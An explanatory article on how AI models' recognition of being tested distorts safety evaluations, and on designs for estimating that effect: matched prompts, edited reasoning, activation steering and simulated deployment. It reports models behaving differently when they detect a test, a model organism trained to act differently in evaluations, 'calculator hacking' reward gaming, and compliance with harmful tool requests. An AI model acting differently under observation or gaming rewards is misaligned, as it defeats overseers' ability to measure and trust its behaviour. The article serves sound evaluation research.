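Even the 10% may not apply to deployment, because the tasks the model didn't recognise as tests may differ from the ones it did. A test that tempts the model openly is probably easier to recognise. If the model had believed the 600 recognised tasks were real work and broken a rule in 20% of them, its rate over all 1,000 tasks would have been 16%.

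*Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) gives a real example of this problem. On a set of harmful requests, the open-weight model QwQ-32B complied in 16.4% of the cases where its reasoning mentioned a test and in 38.8% of the others. The researchers think the requests in the second group were less harmful, so the gap doesn't show that awareness makes the model safer. When they artificially increased the model's awareness, in the experiment described below, it complied more often.

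### Four experimental designs

To estimate the effect of test recognition, an evaluator has to vary recognition and hold everything else constant. None of the four designs in use does this perfectly.

| Design | What stays fixed | What may change besides recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Matched prompts with and without test cues | The model and the requested action | How harmful the request seems; wording and format |
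| Edited reasoning | The model, the prompt and the reasoning before the edit | An inserted sentence may suggest an answer; the model may restate a deleted one |
| Activation steering | The prompt | Other concepts that share the direction; general ability |
| Regenerated replies to real conversations | The conversation up to a user's message | The state of tools; later turns; what users ask of a new model |

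### Matched prompts

Abdelnabi and Salem wrote 150 pairs of harmful requests, such as using a document tool to forge an academic transcript. In each pair, one request named a real institution and the other named a made-up one, such as "Test University". QwQ-32B called the tool in 69.7% of the made-up cases and 36.2% of the real ones. The rates were 37.5% and 20.1% for Qwen3-32B, and 20.8% and 12.0% for a version of DeepSeek-R1.

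The university's made-up name is a hint that the request is a test, but it also makes the request less harmful. A transcript from a university that doesn't exist would deceive few people, so a model might comply more often even if it never considered whether it was being tested.

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, studied 37 open-weight models and tested 35 of them on 200 harmful requests under several framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% with an added statement that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% with a statement that the situation was real. If the models had become more careful only because they recognised a test, the statement that the situation was real should not have lowered compliance too. Both statements may make the consequences of an answer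 more prominent. An academic framing left compliance almost unchanged at 18.1%, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the drop.

The effects behind these averages differ widely between models. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance by 30.1 points in Qwen2-7B. Of 140 comparisons between a framing and the original, 21 showed a statistically significant difference when a language-model judge graded the answers, but only one did when a keyword rule graded them. Evaluators should check the judge's error rates under each framing, because a cue that changes the style of the answers could also change how often the judge misgrades them.

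In a separate experiment, Nayan and colleagues gave a small DeepSeek model 2,587 pairs of real and hypothetical requests. Clear refusals fell from 16.5% to 10.7% under the hypothetical framing, but compliance barely changed, from 11.2% to 11.4%. The share of answers graded as ambiguous rose instead, and it was above 70% in both conditions. Whether the model was less safe under the hypothetical framing therefore depends on what those ambiguous answers contained.

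Removing a cue can also have side effects. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that capable models showed no evaluation awareness once researchers removed the system prompt's metacognitive instructions, which tell a model to reflect on its own thinking. Removing them might also change how a model plans its actions.

Nayan and colleagues also found that models better at telling tests from deployment tended to be less affected by the framing of harmful requests (rank correlation −0.79, or −0.77 after allowing for model size). An evaluator therefore can't use a model's ability to recognise tests as a measure of how much its behaviour changes in them, though the correlation doesn't show that recognition protects a model.

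### Edited reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can insert or delete a remark about being tested and let the model continue. Donnelly and colleagues cite two earlier studies that used this design and got conflicting results. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that adding or removing such reasoning changed how often models took covert actions, while Knecht and colleagues (2026) found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. The two teams studied different behaviours, so both results could be right.

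Aranguri and Bloom (2026), in *Verbalized eval awareness inflates measured safety*, found that models that mentioned a test often behaved more safely. To check whether this correlation was causal, they sampled new continuations from just before and just after such a remark in the reasoning of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. They concluded that the remark itself caused the change in compliance.

Another reason for the disagreement may be that the effect depends on what the model thinks the test is for, as Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) suggest in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*. They ran Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 55 harmful requests, chosen for producing the most remarks about testing, and had a language model sort the remarks.

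| What the model's reasoning mentions | Runs | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 17,889 | 34.7% |
| A test of its capabilities, such as following instructions | 2,863 | 42.6% |
| A test of its safety, such as whether it will refuse | 3,008 | 79.8% |
| Both | 1,982 | 54.1% |
| A test of no stated kind | 1,103 | 77.2% |

The total rate of awareness can therefore stay the same while behaviour changes. Suppose the model mentions a capability test in 100 runs and a safety test in another 100. At the rates in the table, it would refuse in 61% of these 200 runs. If an update changed the split to 150 capability and 50 safety, it would refuse in 52%.

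The requests differ in how often they lead to each kind of remark, so the table alone doesn't show that the remarks cause the refusals. To test whether they do, Zhuang and Aranguri took one run without any such remark for each of 52 requests and replaced a sentence of the reasoning with one beginning "Wait, the user might be testing". They then sampled 50 continuations. The model refused in 48.8% of continuations when the sentence ended "my ability to follow complex instructions", in 58.7% when it ended "me", and in 70.7% when it ended "my ability to refuse".

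The last sentence is practically an instruction to refuse, as the researchers acknowledge, but the other wordings mostly had effects in the same direction. The exception was "If I can generate such content", which was meant to suggest a capability test but raised refusals slightly above the level for "me". The experiment is good evidence that the two kinds of remark have different effects, but weaker evidence for the effect of awareness itself, because the researchers did not insert a neutral sentence for comparison.

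Deleting a remark was less informative. When Zhuang and Aranguri cut off the reasoning just before a remark, about two thirds of the continuations produced another of the same kind, more than half of those in the next sentence. The prompt and earlier reasoning seem to lead Qwen3-32B to the idea whether or not that sentence is there. An evaluator who deleted the sentence and saw no change in behaviour could not conclude that recognition has no effect.

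### Activation steering

Steering leaves the prompt unchanged and can also affect test recognition that the model doesn't state. Abdelnabi and Salem trained a classifier to distinguish reasoning about tests from other reasoning, then adjusted the model's weights along the direction the classifier had learned. The table shows how often the models then carried out the harmful requests that named a real university.

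| Model | Unmodified | Steered towards awareness | Steered away from awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 36.2% | 56.3% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.1% | 22.2% | 41.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 12.0% | 27.5% | 9.4% |

Awareness apparently makes QwQ-32B more likely to take harmful actions, so a test it recognised would make it look worse than it is. Suppressing awareness in Qwen3-32B doubled the harmful actions, so recognising a test could make that model look safer than it is. An evaluator therefore can't assume that recognition always makes a model look safer.

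The result for Qwen3-32B is hard to interpret because steering in either direction raised the rate. The researchers also allowed edits away from awareness to be up to five times as strong as edits towards it, so part of the effect could be general damage to the model. With about 150 requests, the changes of two or three points are only three or four requests each. The choice of scorer mattered here too. When a judge decided whether models had carried out requests in two other datasets, steering made no significant difference. The researchers suggest the judge may have misread subtle refusals. The figures above come from a program that only checked for a tool call.

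Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved more like Qwen3-32B. In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn describes how Anthropic suppressed features of the model associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. Recognising the test may have made the model misbehave less, but the suppression might also have increased misbehaviour because it made the model worse at noticing suspicious content.

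Comparing a steering direction with others can show whether its effect is specific to that direction. Nayan and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at three layers. Steering towards deployment lowered the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 points and steering towards evaluation raised it by the same amount, while random directions had no such effect. In their matched prompts, however, mentioning a grader lowered average compliance, so the two methods gave opposite results. Zhuang and Aranguri cite work in which unrelated directions suppressed awareness as effectively as directions made for that purpose.

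Evaluators also need to check the strength of the steering. Heidari and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B returned empty answers at some strengths and layers, and they excluded those cases from their averages. Counting empty answers as runs without a violation would make the model look safer when the steering had only stopped it from answering.

### Validating steering on a known behaviour

Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Steering evaluation-aware language models to act like they are deployed*, checked their method on a model organism whose behaviour in tests they knew. Donnelly and colleagues report that the model was trained to write type hints (optional labels in Python code that state what kind of value a variable holds) in evaluations but not in deployment. It also learned to treat any interaction with a certain fictional evaluation company as a test. Steering the model to act as if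 it were deployed reduced the type hints, so the method changed a behaviour known to depend on recognising the test.

Steering might suppress type hints everywhere, so a fall in type hints doesn't by itself show that it worked as intended. Suppose the organism uses them in 80% of programs when the test cue is present and 20% when it isn't. If steering works as intended, the first figure should fall to about 20% and the second should stay the same. If both fall to 5%, steering has changed how the organism writes code in general.

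According to *measuring non verbalised eval awareness by implanting eval*, these organisms state nearly all of their awareness by default, but they showed significant unstated awareness when told to answer immediately without reasoning. An evaluator who wants to use steering against unstated awareness should therefore repeat the check under that condition.

Type hints are also harmless, so the organism can't show whether steering makes a model more willing to break rules for reasons other than reduced test awareness. This is plausible because Aranguri and Bloom found that directions for suppressing awareness overlap with directions for the user's intent. Researchers could test for it by training a second organism to break a rule in 10% of runs whether or not it recognises a test. Steering should leave that rate at 10%, and any change would be a side effect.

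### Replies to real conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe a method developed at OpenAI that avoids most test cues. They take a random user message from real ChatGPT traffic, keep the conversation up to that point, and have an unreleased model write the next reply. Graders built on GPT-5 then look for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the same graders examine the model's actual traffic, which shows how accurate the predictions were.

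The models mentioned being tested about as often in these simulations as in production, and far less often than in traditional evaluations. The similarity to production makes the first bracket in the formula above small, so recognition should cause little error even if it strongly affects behaviour. However, the researchers rely on stated awareness, so unstated awareness could still differ between the simulations and production.

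When the frequency of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 84% of cases. For the kinds of misbehaviour where it could be compared with a set of deliberately difficult prompts, the method was right in 92% of cases, while predictions based on the prompts were right in 54%. But its predictions for GPT-5.4 were no better on average than assuming the previous model's rates would continue, partly because many rates hardly changed.

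The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the reward in training that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies to its own users' conversations. Any remaining difference from real traffic had to come from the simulated environment, such as tools that worked differently. These environment differences caused most of the largest errors, and without them the worst prediction would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. A low rate in a simulation may therefore have nothing to do with the model recognizing a test.

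The method estimates the deployment rate directly, but it doesn't show how much recognition changed the result of an earlier test, because the tasks differ. An evaluator could combine two designs by adding a test cue to half of the real conversations and comparing the replies. The simulation also leaves out later turns, and most of the experiments exclude business customers, the API and coding agents, where some serious violations would occur.

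Few evaluators can use the full method because, as OpenAI points out, companies usually can't share private conversations with outsiders. Williams and colleagues used the public WildChat collection instead, and the predictions they got from it were weaker but still informative.

### Reporting a range or a limited result

Evaluators often can't run any of these experiments well enough to estimate the effect. They can instead report the range of deployment rates consistent with the data, along with the assumptions behind it. Suppose the evaluator in the first example knows which 600 runs the model recognised as tests, and that the model will face the same tasks in deployment without taking them for tests. The other 400 runs contain 40 violations, which contribute four percentage points to the deployment rate. The evaluator doesn't know what the model would have done in the 600 recognised runs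 if it had not recognised them.

| Assumption about the 600 recognised tasks | Deployment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 4% to 64% |
| Recognition never makes the model break more rules | 4.6% to 64% |
| As above, and the model would break a rule in at most 20% of them | 4.6% to 16% |
| The model would behave as in the other 400 | 10% |

Sampling error would widen each range. The second assumption is doubtful for a model like QwQ-32B, which carried out more harmful requests when steered towards awareness. The 20% limit also needs evidence, for example from an experiment with matched prompts. If the evaluator knows only which runs mention a test, the range has to allow for the possibility that the model also recognised the test in some of the others.

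When an evaluator needs to know whether the rate is below a limit, they can calculate how much recognition would have to affect the rate to change the answer. For a limit of 8%, recognition would have to hide violations in (8 − 4.6) ÷ 0.6 = 5.7% of the recognised runs. If good experiments show an effect well below that, the model passes despite the uncertainty.

The evaluator can also report the result for test conditions only, stating that the model broke a rule in 4.6% of these runs and recognised the test in about 60% of them. This is accurate, but it may mislead a reader who uses it to compare models. If an updated version recognised 80% of the tests and otherwise behaved as before, its measured rate would fall to 2.8%, and it would look safer even though its behaviour in deployment had not changed. Test results from different versions are therefore comparable only if recognition is similar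 or doesn't affect behaviour.

### When an evaluator gives no verdict

Sometimes the range is too wide to be useful. Apollo Research, for example, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because early versions so often mentioned that they were being tested.

A made-up example shows why such results are hard to use. Suppose a model mentions the test in 80% of runs and never breaks a rule in those runs, but breaks one in 2% of the others. The measured rate of rule-breaking is then 0.4%. Without further assumptions, the deployment rate for the same tasks could be anywhere from 0.4% to 80.4%, and more runs of the same test would not narrow that range much. To narrow the range for its own results, Apollo would have needed more realistic tests or evidence about how awareness affected the model's behaviour.

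AISI did report conclusions about an early snapshot of the same model, which seldom mentioned being evaluated during AISI's tasks but often recognised an evaluation when asked. An evaluator who withholds a verdict only when a model often mentions being tested would treat the model more favourably once it stopped doing so. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Claude Mythos acted on awareness of testing that did not appear in its reasoning. A rule for withholding verdicts should therefore also depend on how well the model recognises the tests when asked, and the evaluator should set the rule before seeing the results.

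A withheld verdict is not evidence that the model is misaligned, and a developer should not count it as a pass. The evaluator can still publish confirmed violations, which show that the model will break a rule in at least some circumstances, even if it believed it was being tested.
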